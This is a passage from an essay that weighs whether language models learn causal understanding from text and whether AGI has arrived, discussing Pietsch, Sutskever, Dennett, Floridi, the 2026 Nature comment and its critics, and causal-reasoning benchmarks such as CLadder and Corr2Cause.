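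Pietsch starts from a method John Stuart Mill made famous in the nineteenth century. Suppose someone in an unfamiliar room wants to know which switch works the ceiling light. They flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference, and if it doesn't, the switch is irrelevant, at least while the others stay as they are. The comparison works only if nothing else that matters has changed, a condition Pietsch calls homogeneity.

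He then treats text as a record of such trials. Each earlier word, together with its position, is like a switch, and the next word is like the light. Take a simplified version of his example, in which a model has to predict the last word of four sentences:

- The German word for "dog" is "Hund".
- The German term for "dog" is "Hund".
- The French word for "dog" is "chien".
- The German word for "cat" is "Katze".

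The first two sentences show that swapping "word" for "term" doesn't change the answer. The others show that changing "German" or "dog" does. A model that ignores either "German" or "dog" will get at least one sentence wrong, and so will a model that treats "term" as important. Either mistake raises the loss, so gradient descent tends to strengthen the connections that carry the relevant words and weaken the rest. The next word is rarely certain, so in practice a relevant word is one that changes the probabilities of what comes next.

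On this account, variety matters more than repetition. If the training text contained only the first sentence and one that gave "chat" as the French term for "cat", there would be no way to tell which of the three changes mattered. Pietsch notes that OpenAI wanted GPT-2's training text to come from as many kinds of source as possible, and that developers usually delete duplicate sentences. When the text leaves several possibilities open, he thinks the network's narrower layers push it towards a simple one by forcing it to compress.

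Pietsch doesn't claim that the process always works. Gradient descent can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best, and the training text may not vary enough. He also has to assume that the earlier words contain everything that affects the next one, or at least enough to make its probability stable. This assumption can fail because a writer's mood or surroundings can also affect the next word.

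His argument explains how prediction can separate relevant words from words that only accompany them. But a model in pre-training learns only from the variations that writers happened to produce, while an experimenter can choose which switch to flip. If the people in a house always press two switches together, even a very long record of the switches and the light won't show which switch works the light.

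### Differences among words and differences among things

A weather diary might contain the sentence "The barometer needle fell overnight, and the next day brought a storm". Changing "fell" to "rose" changes the likely ending from a storm to sunshine. By Pietsch's method, the word "fell" therefore makes a difference to the word "storm", even though the needle's movement makes no difference to the weather.

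The blog New Savanna makes a more general form of this objection to Sutskever. Text comes from people thinking about the world, so a model of text may come to resemble their concepts, but the world itself is not in the text. People also disagree. No single reality fits what both astronomers and believers in a flat Earth write, so a model that predicts both well has learned about two groups of people.

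Pietsch replies that if developers choose the training text adequately, the causal structure that a model finds in it will represent corresponding relationships in the world. He grants that it is not obvious that a model could learn a word's meaning from neighbouring words alone, but holds that the success of LLMs justifies the approach in hindsight.

The first part of the reply can work for the barometer. An adequate collection would include stories in which a child pushes the needle down and the sun shines anyway. A model that has read them can lower its loss by distinguishing a needle that someone pushed from one that fell by itself. Pietsch's own example of a misleading sign also depends on what the text includes. Rain makes a street wet, and people in raincoats accompany wet streets 95% of the time. He says a model should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly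 would cause errors. That is right when the model can also read whether it rained. But if a diary mentions only the raincoats, they are the best evidence available, and a good predictor would use them.

The appeal to success is weaker, because we would expect fluent and sensible text from a model that had learned how people think about the world, whether or not they are right. Success is stronger evidence when the correct answer doesn't depend on human opinion. For example, knowing what most people believe about the Sun doesn't help to predict the next entry in a new table of sunrise times.

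Sutskever also replies that facts about the world slowly leak into text. He told Huang that networks trained only on text, which had never seen "a single photon", knew that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thinks seeing makes such things quicker to learn, but that enough text can make up for not seeing. Colour is a favourable case for his argument, because how similar two colours look depends on human perception, and people have written a great deal about it. Text should be a poorer guide to things that few people have observed or that most people have misunderstood.

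### How much a low loss proves

A model can predict perfectly without having found the true process. The needle model and the pressure model from Pearl's argument give every record of readings and storms the same probability, so they compress it equally well. Their predictions differ only when the text includes a case such as the child pushing the needle. Perfect prediction therefore requires the true process only if the text is varied enough for every other model to fail somewhere.

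Real models are not perfect predictors, and developers train them to lower their average loss per token. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. A model that cannot solve the mystery has a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, on the culprit's name. Solving it would remove that loss, but the average over the whole book would fall by only about 0.00002 bits per token, which is too little to notice.

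A shortcut can also earn much of that small saving. Imagine that in 80% of novels the culprit is the suspect with the best alibi, because authors like to surprise their readers. A model that has learned this habit gives that suspect a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. Its average loss on the name is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.12 bits.

It has made just over half of the possible saving without following any clues. Similarly, a model that adds units and tens but never carries will get 55% of the 10,000 sums right. It will get nearly all the sums in its training text right if few of them need carrying.

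Sutskever's side has a good answer to the first calculation. Keeping track of who knows what helps a model predict what characters say to one another on hundreds of pages, as well as the culprit's name, and it also helps with letters, court records and news reports. An ability with so many uses can reduce the total loss a lot. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, further reductions must come from harder ones, so they are more likely to need real reasoning.

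This makes it reasonable to expect that better predictors generally understand more. But a low loss doesn't show that a model understands any particular subject, since the subject may be rare in the training text or a shortcut may work nearly as well. To find out whether a model is using a shortcut, researchers have to test cases where the shortcut fails, such as a novel whose culprit has no alibi, or look for the rule inside the trained model.

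### What rewarding correct answers changes

Prediction and truth can also pull apart, as a derivation in Pietsch's paper implies. Suppose that a share y of the writers who add 27 and 15 write 42, while the rest make mistakes, and that the model gives 42 a probability of x. Its average loss is

−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x),

which is lowest when x = y. If 90% of writers get the sum right, the best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the mistakes the other 0.1. Pre-training thus teaches a model how often people go wrong along with what is correct.

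Reinforcement learning on checked answers has a different optimum. If the model earns 1 point for 42 and nothing for any other answer, its expected reward is x, the probability that it answers 42. This is highest when x = 1, however often people make the mistake. That removes one reason to doubt that LLMs can understand, namely that they would be bound to repeat common errors.

But the reward depends on the answer, so a shortcut that reaches the right answer is rewarded as much as a sound explanation. In the basic method, as Sutskever has described it, the model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, a grader scores the solution, and that score counts for every step. A mistaken step that happens to lead to a correct answer is therefore rewarded too. One remedy is to grade the steps themselves. The New Atlantis reports that a model did meaningfully better in mathematics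 when OpenAI had people grade each step of its reasoning than when only correct answers were rewarded. Checking steps is harder when the question is why a bridge fell, because the right answer may not be known in advance.

This training also means that Sutskever's original argument accounts for less of what LLMs are. In 2023 he told Huang that the later stage of training taught a model how to behave but gave it no new knowledge. By late 2025 he thought, based on what people said online, that developers were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

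### Sutskever's later doubts

Sutskever was much less satisfied with LLMs by November 2025, when he spoke to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. He was then running his own company, SSI. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", he said, and he called this very fundamental. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He found it hard to reconcile this behaviour with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

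Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, only more so. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, make up variations and train models on all of them. He suspected that they also choose reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind, which would raise test scores more than it improved other work. He also raised the possibility that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused.

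He cited no experiments for these conjectures. They were also about the models of 2025, so the story of the two bugs may be out of date. But higher scores since then don't by themselves prove him wrong, because more practice would also raise the first student's marks.

Sutskever did not withdraw his earlier argument, and he still described the training text as the world "as projected by people onto text". But he now said that a fifteen-year-old, who has read only a tiny fraction of that text, knows much less than a model yet knows it "much more deeply somehow". If so, a system can predict very well across a huge range of subjects and still lack some of the understanding that people get from far less. A low loss shows that a model predicts text similar to its training text well, and a model trained on trillions of words will seldom encounter anything very different.

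He does not think the gap has to last. He said evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but hardly to do mathematics or write programs, which they also learn reliably. He takes this as a sign that there is a better general way of learning, which machines could also use. He told Patel that he had opinions about what it was but was not free to discuss them.

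## The argument that general intelligence does not need understanding

Sutskever and Hinton defend LLMs by arguing that a good enough predictor comes to understand. Other defenders question the sceptical argument's first premise, that general intelligence requires understanding why things happen. Some think a machine could do everything a generally intelligent person does without understanding any of it. Others think the word "understanding" refers to nothing beyond the ability to do those things.

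### Turing's change of question

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the game now called the Turing test. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. In March 2025, researchers found that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real humans to be human, according to an article by Johnson for the University of California.

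Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he did not say that a thinking machine could do without understanding. In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. These are what-if questions about the reasons for choosing a word, much like those in Woodward's test. ChatGPT can easily write a sonnet on demand, as Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) notes, but in Turing's exam the evidence of understanding comes from defending the sonnet.

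### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the idea that things can work well even if nothing understands how they work. His main example was natural selection. In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that on Darwin's theory nobody needs to know how to make a perfect and beautiful machine to make one. Dennett thought Darwin had shown just that. Animals vary, those that see a little better leave more offspring, and over many generations an eye develops, although nothing in the process represents what an eye is for.

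In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks very similar. Gaudí had plans and could give reasons for them. There are also reasons for the mound's shape, but no termite knows them. Training an LLM is more like natural selection than architecture, since gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss and nobody writes down the rules that result. "We do not understand why we were successful", the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article.

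Dennett thought that human comprehension is real, comes in degrees, and is made of competences, since a brain understands things although none of its neurons does. On this view, a machine with enough of the right competences would understand without any further ingredient.

Natural selection also shows the drawbacks of designing without understanding. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and goes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish ancestors, and small changes never removed the loop as necks grew longer. An engineer who knew what the nerve was for would run it straight to the larynx. A process without understanding can produce superb designs given enough trials, but it needs new trials whenever the problem changes. If general intelligence includes coping quickly with new problems,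 this is a reason to accept the sceptics' premise.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that AI has separated acting successfully from being intelligent. He defines an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and adapts as a result of what happens, none of which requires a mind. An LLM can produce a competent essay without knowing what the essay is about, just as a dishwasher gets plates clean without washing them as a person would.

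Floridi also argues that unintelligent machines succeed because people rebuild the surroundings to suit them, which he calls "enveloping". A dishwasher's simple mechanism would be useless at a kitchen sink, so manufacturers put a box around it and arrange everything inside to suit it. LLMs have envelopes too, such as software projects with automatic tests. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on the software around the model.

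But the envelope explains less of a machine's success when tasks are more varied and nobody has adapted them to the machine. Even with the standard software, Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Floridi does not claim that his unintelligent agents will become AGI. His argument shows that a machine can succeed at a task without intelligence, but leaves open whether it could succeed at nearly every task that way.

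### The claim that AGI is already here

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and Bergen answer yes and say that the evidence is clear. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which Feser quotes and attacks in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). They then describe general intelligence as sufficient breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning doing well in those areas.

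The standard for general intelligence is what an individual person can do. A system therefore need not be perfect, master every field, resemble a human brain or surpass humanity, because no person does all of that. Johnson describes three levels of evidence. At the Turing-test level, a system shows basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it achieves results such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which the comment does not require because hardly any human makes them. According to the comment, the best LLMs had already reached the expert level.

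The argument doesn't rely on any one test. A system might have memorised the answers to an exam, but a general ability would explain its success in exams, conversation, proofs and programming together. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Its authors, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, say that with other people we do not "peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We infer it from what people say and do, and the authors want us to treat machines the same way.

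Chen, Belkin and colleagues accept that understanding is relevant to general intelligence, but treat it as something that shows in behaviour. They are not arguing for intelligence without understanding. They dismiss demands for a body, independent goals and fast learning as irrelevant, but when critics say that LLMs have no model of the world, they reply that LLMs do have one, in the only sense that matters.

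### Parrots and falling pillows

The comment's critics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training text. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that LLMs solve new, unpublished mathematics problems and that training them on code improves their reasoning in other areas, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. Chen and colleagues also complain that after every success, defenders of the parrot theory predict failure only at the next step. That complaint is fair against the claim that LLMs cannot solve new problems, but not against the claim that they attach no meaning to their words, because that claim never implied a particular failure. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven distinct claims under the label.

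When the comment appeared, some of the mathematical evidence was weaker than it looked. AI systems had helped solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but at least four of these supposedly new results repeated published work, according to a paper quoted by a reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). A proof of a result nobody had published before would be much harder to explain as retrieval.

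Other readers of Leiter Reports said that LLMs can interpolate, or fill in between the examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One reply was that this distinction breaks down when each example has very many features. Suppose that 1,000 examples each consist of 10,000 independent measurements. The chance that a new example lies between the lowest and highest previous values on any one measurement is 999/1,001. The chance that it does so on all of them is

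(999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002.

Nearly every new example therefore lies outside the old range on at least one feature. Real features are not independent, which makes a new example more likely to fall inside the range than calculated. Still, the calculation shows why the claim that a model "only interpolates" does little to predict which new cases it will get wrong.

The comment holds that having a world model takes "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", which is close to Woodward's standard for understanding. As evidence, it offers an LLM's correct prediction that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will break and a pillow will not. This is weak evidence, because people have written about broken glasses countless times. The comment calls such questions counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms this one is about an intervention. A counterfactual question would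 be whether a glass that broke yesterday would have survived on a carpet. A better test would describe an invented material with unusual properties and ask what happens when it is dropped on several kinds of floor.

### The same answers by different methods

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the comment weakens the meaning of AGI. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They think this requires reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks seldom test. Benchmarks are also easy to game. For example, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd answers.

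They also argue that matching answers can come from different methods. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, LLMs and humans judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment or became less confident, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

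Chen, Belkin and colleagues can accept these results and keep their method, because behaviour revealed the difference in both cases. We know that pigeons don't reason about people because of everything else they fail to do. The experimenters examined the models' confidence and reasons as well as their verdicts, which revealed that the models handled uncertainty differently. The objection is a good reason to test systems more widely, with private questions and changed conditions, but it does not show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

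Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. This is weak evidence against the comment. How much a technology adds to the economy also depends on its price, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, so a system could be generally intelligent and still add little to productivity.

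### What a known mechanism explains

Vannacci (2026) rejects the inference to the best explanation that LLMs are intelligent, because he thinks there is a better explanation. His letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, so we have to explain what people do by their intelligence. But people built LLMs and know their operating principle, the "statistical optimization of token prediction". He thinks this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do without adding intelligence.

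But the principle applies equally to a model that adds 27 and 15 correctly and to one that gets the sum wrong, so it cannot explain why one of them is right. That depends on what training produced, which could be a method of addition or a memory of this particular sum. Similarly, brain cells pass signals to one another in both good and bad mathematicians. A simple description of a mechanism does not show that nothing complicated is going on, as *Against LLM Reductionism* also argues.

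No computer could pass Vannacci's own test for AGI. He would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour, but every computer's behaviour follows from its mechanism. People would also fail the test if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

He is right, however, that where an answer came from should affect what we infer from it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point with an analogy in the comments on Daily Nous. In a grocery shop, a glance tells us that the fruit was grown, but if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit, we should look more closely. Developers have trained LLMs to produce text like ours, so a good paragraph is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from an LLM than when it comes from a person writing without help. Weaker evidence can still add up, particularly when the system answers questions unlike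 anything in its training data.

### Imitation and the real thing

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to treat thoughtful-looking language as evidence of thought, because engineers design LLMs to produce such language. He would say only that an LLM that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law.

Salvaggio concedes that the distinction matters less for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't. This helps Chen, Belkin and colleagues a good deal, because his charge of circularity is strong for conversation, where the text might fool a human judge, but much weaker for proofs that a computer checks or predictions that an experiment tests. Many explanations of why things happen can also be tested, because they imply what will happen if someone changes a cause. For example, however eloquently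 a model explains why a pump keeps failing, an engineer can fix the supposed cause and see whether the failures stop.

Feser argues that the comment's definition does not distinguish real intelligence from imitation. If cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence, the definition is circular. If they are simply tasks such as mathematics and writing, a good imitation of intelligence would meet it. He defines intelligence instead as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Following Searle, he holds that algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He therefore sees no need to weigh evidence about LLMs, just as nobody needs evidence to decide whether Penn and Teller's stagecraft is real magic.

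The objection about definitions is weaker than it seems. People could recognise gold long before they knew its atomic makeup because they started with clear samples and improved their tests. The comment similarly starts with humans as clear cases of general intelligence and pocket calculators as clear cases without it. Feser can reply that better tests eventually separated gold from its imitations, but he would then be accepting that evidence matters.

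The comparison with magic is circular. Ordinary methods cannot produce real magic because magic is, by definition, not ordinary. But the two sides disagree about whether physical processes can produce intelligence, and most scientists think that brains are an example. The results also differ, because a conjuror only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a correct proof does prove its theorem, whoever or whatever found it. One of Feser's readers asked whether his view implies that there is anything computers will never be able to do. If it doesn't, it has no bearing on how capable LLMs can become.

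### What is left to deny

Suppose a future system can do almost everything people can do with their minds, including diagnosing faults in unfamiliar machines, correcting people's explanations and saying what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A person who still denies that it understands might mean that it has no experiences, or that its words lack the right connection to the world. Either could be true without being a reason to expect the system to fail at anything.

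If the denial instead means the system will get some explanations wrong, then its ability isn't fully general yet. The philosopher of law Brian Leiter gives a likely example in the discussion on his blog. He says LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like real judges, because they learn from written judgments, which leave out some of the judges' reasons. An LLM that doesn't understand why judges decide as they do would then fail to predict some of their decisions.

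A broad cognitive definition of AGI makes it hard to defend the idea of general intelligence without any understanding of why things happen. Explaining why a bridge fell or a proof doesn't work is a cognitive task, so a system that can do *almost all* cognitive tasks must be able to do much of what Woodward and Hills require for understanding. The first premise of the sceptical argument is therefore close to true by definition, but only if understanding is treated as an ability.

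The view that only ability matters also has a problem, since it implies that Block's imaginary look-up machine would be intelligent. Maudlin raises this objection to the comment on Daily Nous. He adds that LLMs are proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers and be much smaller than a giant table, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which he would have to show.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues could answer that good behaviour is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. No real machine could hold the table, so the table cannot explain a real machine's success with new questions. They could also appeal to functionalism, which usually defines mental states by how they interact with one another as well as with inputs and outputs. A table has no such interacting states, so a functionalist can deny that it is intelligent. Salvaggio describes functionalism as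 the view that anything that behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent, but that view is closer to behaviourism.

Both answers imply that understanding is more than ability and depends on what happens inside a system. They leave open how much we can infer about a system's inner workings from its general ability, a question some researchers have tried to answer with mathematical proofs.

### Different definitions, different verdicts

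Much of the dispute about whether AGI has arrived comes from how people define it. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman has claimed AGI in a sense that nobody can test. In September 2026, he welcomed journalists to the age of AGI. When one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said that the term no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

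More specific standards give different results for the same generation of systems. The lowest is the "Emerging AGI" level on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, reproduced by ESSEC Metalab, which requires only performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human's.

| Standard | Have current systems met it? | Does it require understanding why? |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale | Yes, since the chatbots of 2023 | Hardly |
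| Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Yes, according to Chen, Belkin and colleagues | Yes, as an ability to answer what-if questions |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Only where the work does |
| Achieving goals reliably in a wide range of environments | No, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Probably, when conditions change |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Disputed | Not by definition, but it would help |

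Huxiu reports a case that bears on the economic standard. An AI system running a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind with the rent and approved staff leave without question. One shop proves little about other work, but the case shows how a system can do well in exams and still lack the judgement a job requires.

The evidence on learning is mixed. GPT-6 Astra worked through ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the median human and made up its own notation for unfamiliar games, but Huxiu says it discarded the notation after each task, so it could not build on what it had worked out. The *Nature* comment treats speed of learning as irrelevant because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but a person starting an unfamiliar job needs to learn it fast, so speed of learning is plausibly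 one of the abilities that matter for general intelligence.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. ZDNet Korea cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce human-level AI. They were predicting progress from an earlier generation of models, and each could have had a different definition of human-level AI in mind. Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, because a system that had crossed the threshold would have ended the argument. But people who use different thresholds can keep disagreeing however capable the system becomes.

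*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the comment, instead answers yes in one sense and no in another, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities. That is a reasonable way to apply the word "AGI", but whether we call an LLM AGI doesn't affect whether it can work out why an unfamiliar machine has failed.

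## Whether models can learn causes from text

Pearl's theorem is about learning from observations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reply that text also reports interventions. The results of old experiments don't help much with a system that nobody has investigated, so they asked whether a machine could learn *how to experiment* from records of other people's experiments, and then experiment on something new.

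### Learning to experiment by imitation

One experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. In every round, a program chose at random which variables affected which, and how strongly. A player first had five moves to explore, each of which set one variable and showed what happened to the others. The player then had to make one named variable as high as possible. An expert program played very well by setting each variable in turn, working out the causal structure and choosing the best move. The learner was a neural network that never played during training and only learned to predict the expert's next move, much as an LLM learns to predict the next token.

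In the training rounds, the researchers made sure that D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test rounds, D strongly affected E, and the network had to choose its own actions. A network that had only memorised which variables the expert changes to raise E would never have chosen D, but this one earned close to the highest possible reward.

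Cruder rules could also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's moves with those of four such rules. One rule repeats whichever exploratory move gave the target its highest value. It fails when the best move is the opposite of a harmful one. For example, if setting D to −2 sharply lowered E, the player should probably raise D. Another rule handles this by finding the move that changed the target most and reversing it if the target fell. The other two use only correlations. The network matched the expert's choices significantly better than any of the four rules.

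None of this contradicts Pearl's theorem. The network had passively learned a method for finding causes, but it still had to intervene during the test, and further experiments confirmed that watching the variables was not enough. The setup was also much tidier than ordinary text, because the worlds were tiny and had no feedback loops, and the training record consisted entirely of complete, well-chosen experiments.

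### What explanations added

Learning to predict explanations in words helped networks with a harder task. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each round the network earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one secretly chosen feature. The network could also change objects, so it could make one of them the only square, pick it up and see whether the reward came. During training it also had to predict short explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape was the right feature and that this object was uniquely square. Networks trained without explanations learned the task less readily and performed worse on new cases.

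In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the examples could not show which feature mattered. The networks were then tested with a different object unique in each feature. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations therefore supplied information that the rest of the data could not. But since the same examples led to different choices depending on the explanations, a false explanation would presumably have influenced a network just as effectively.

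Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked rounds in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the worked rounds included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected worked rounds that produced good results on the two familiar features, so the test shows what a pure predictor could do with good help rather than how well it would usually do.

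### A cause to recall and a cause to work out

Here are two causal questions that an examiner might put to a model.

*Recall: Does a town's altitude affect its average temperature, or does its temperature affect its altitude?*

*Derivation: Being zorp affects whether people are glim and whether they are fask. Being glim also affects whether they are fask, and there are no other common causes. Half of all people are zorp. Would more people be fask if everyone were glim than if nobody were?*

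| | Share who are glim | Fask, among the glim | Fask, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorp | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Not zorp | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A model can find the answer to the altitude question in any encyclopedia, but it has to work out the other answer from the table. Overall, 58% of glim people are fask, against 32% of the rest, so being glim seems to make people fask. But most glim people are zorp, and zorp people are often fask anyway. Half of all people are zorp, so if everyone were glim, the share who are fask would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. If nobody were glim, it would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The answer is therefore no, because being glim makes people less likely to be fask.

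Some of the best-known early work, by Kıcıman and colleagues in 2023, mostly tested recall. Lampinen and colleagues describe it as a study of what language models know about real-world causal structure. Such knowledge is useful, but correct answers are compatible with the "causal parrots" view that models repeat causal claims from their training text.

Examiners can make recall harder in several ways, and each has a gap.

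| Change to the question | What it blocks | What might still give a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered facts, such as a world where salt makes ice harder to melt | Repeating what is true in the real world | Restating the altered fact without using it |
| Invented variables, such as "zorp" | Looking up facts about the variables | Recognising a familiar type of question |
| An unseen causal structure | Reusing the answer for a known structure | A shortcut that works for most structures |

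### High scores on formal tests

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, has about 10,000 questions of the glim type. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, a program builds each question from a causal graph, computes the answer and fits everything into a template in ordinary language. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing gets about half of them right. The table combines the original results, as *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports them, with newer results on new questions from the same program.

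| System | CLadder accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 | 62.0% |
| Random forest trained on CLadder questions | 87% |
| Current reasoning models | Regularly over 90% |

The newer results come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* by Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), who do not believe the results show causal reasoning. They used a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. It relied on superficial features of the questions and had no means of causal inference. They also found that many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". Comparing 58% with 32% would give the wrong answer about glim people, but a rule of this kind almost always works on CLadder's own questions about average effects.

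Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background statement and the description of the causal graph, which formal reasoning needs. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models with high CLadder scores also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording and design. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many copies of its data online.

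The deletion experiment discredits the test more than the models. A statistician who had to answer yes or no without seeing the graph would probably also compare the two probabilities, and would usually be right. Nobody outside the companies can check what the models were trained on. The models' failure on CounterBench counts more against them, because a general grasp of causal inference should carry over to similar questions. Jin and colleagues found that replacing nouns with nonsense words made almost no difference to scores. That is good evidence that the models were not recalling facts, but they could still have recognised the question templates.

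Corr2Cause, another early test, requires models to work out which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. Suppose that A and B are unrelated, that each correlates with C, and that there are no hidden common causes. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because any other arrangement of the arrows would normally make A and B correlate with each other. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that ordinary models did well after extensive training on such questions but failed after even a small change, such as renaming the variables. Someone who had followed the argument about A, B and C could still follow it with different names. The paper also reports that reasoning models did better.

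Newer tests are designed to make shortcuts fail. In *CausalFlip* (2026), methods that relied heavily on wording patterns failed, while training on intermediate reasoning steps improved accuracy. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) has 174 questions about 139 real datasets and scores the choice of method separately from the arithmetic. In the glim question, the causal step is deciding to work out the effect separately for zorp and other people. If a model did this and then multiplied wrongly, that error would reveal much less about its causal reasoning than comparing 58% with 32% would.

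Comparisons with people give some reason to doubt that models merely imitate them. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models on 11 judgements about an effect with two independent causes. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever there is smoke or a fault, and each is present half the time. If the alarm sounds, the chance of a fault is 2/3. If we then learn that there is smoke, we should lower that chance to 1/2, because smoke already explains the alarm. People typically lower their estimates too little. Most of the models did not share this bias and followed the rules of probability more closely. People, according to the paper, seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned. Considering only the stated causes improves scores on a test like this, but is less suited to real problems, where the causes are rarely all listed.

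### Finding out what starts the machine

Most of these tests put all the relevant information in the question, but in "blicket" experiments, which psychologists designed for children, the player has to gather it. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an AND rule, all of them must be on the machine. With four objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so the player starts with 32 hypotheses.

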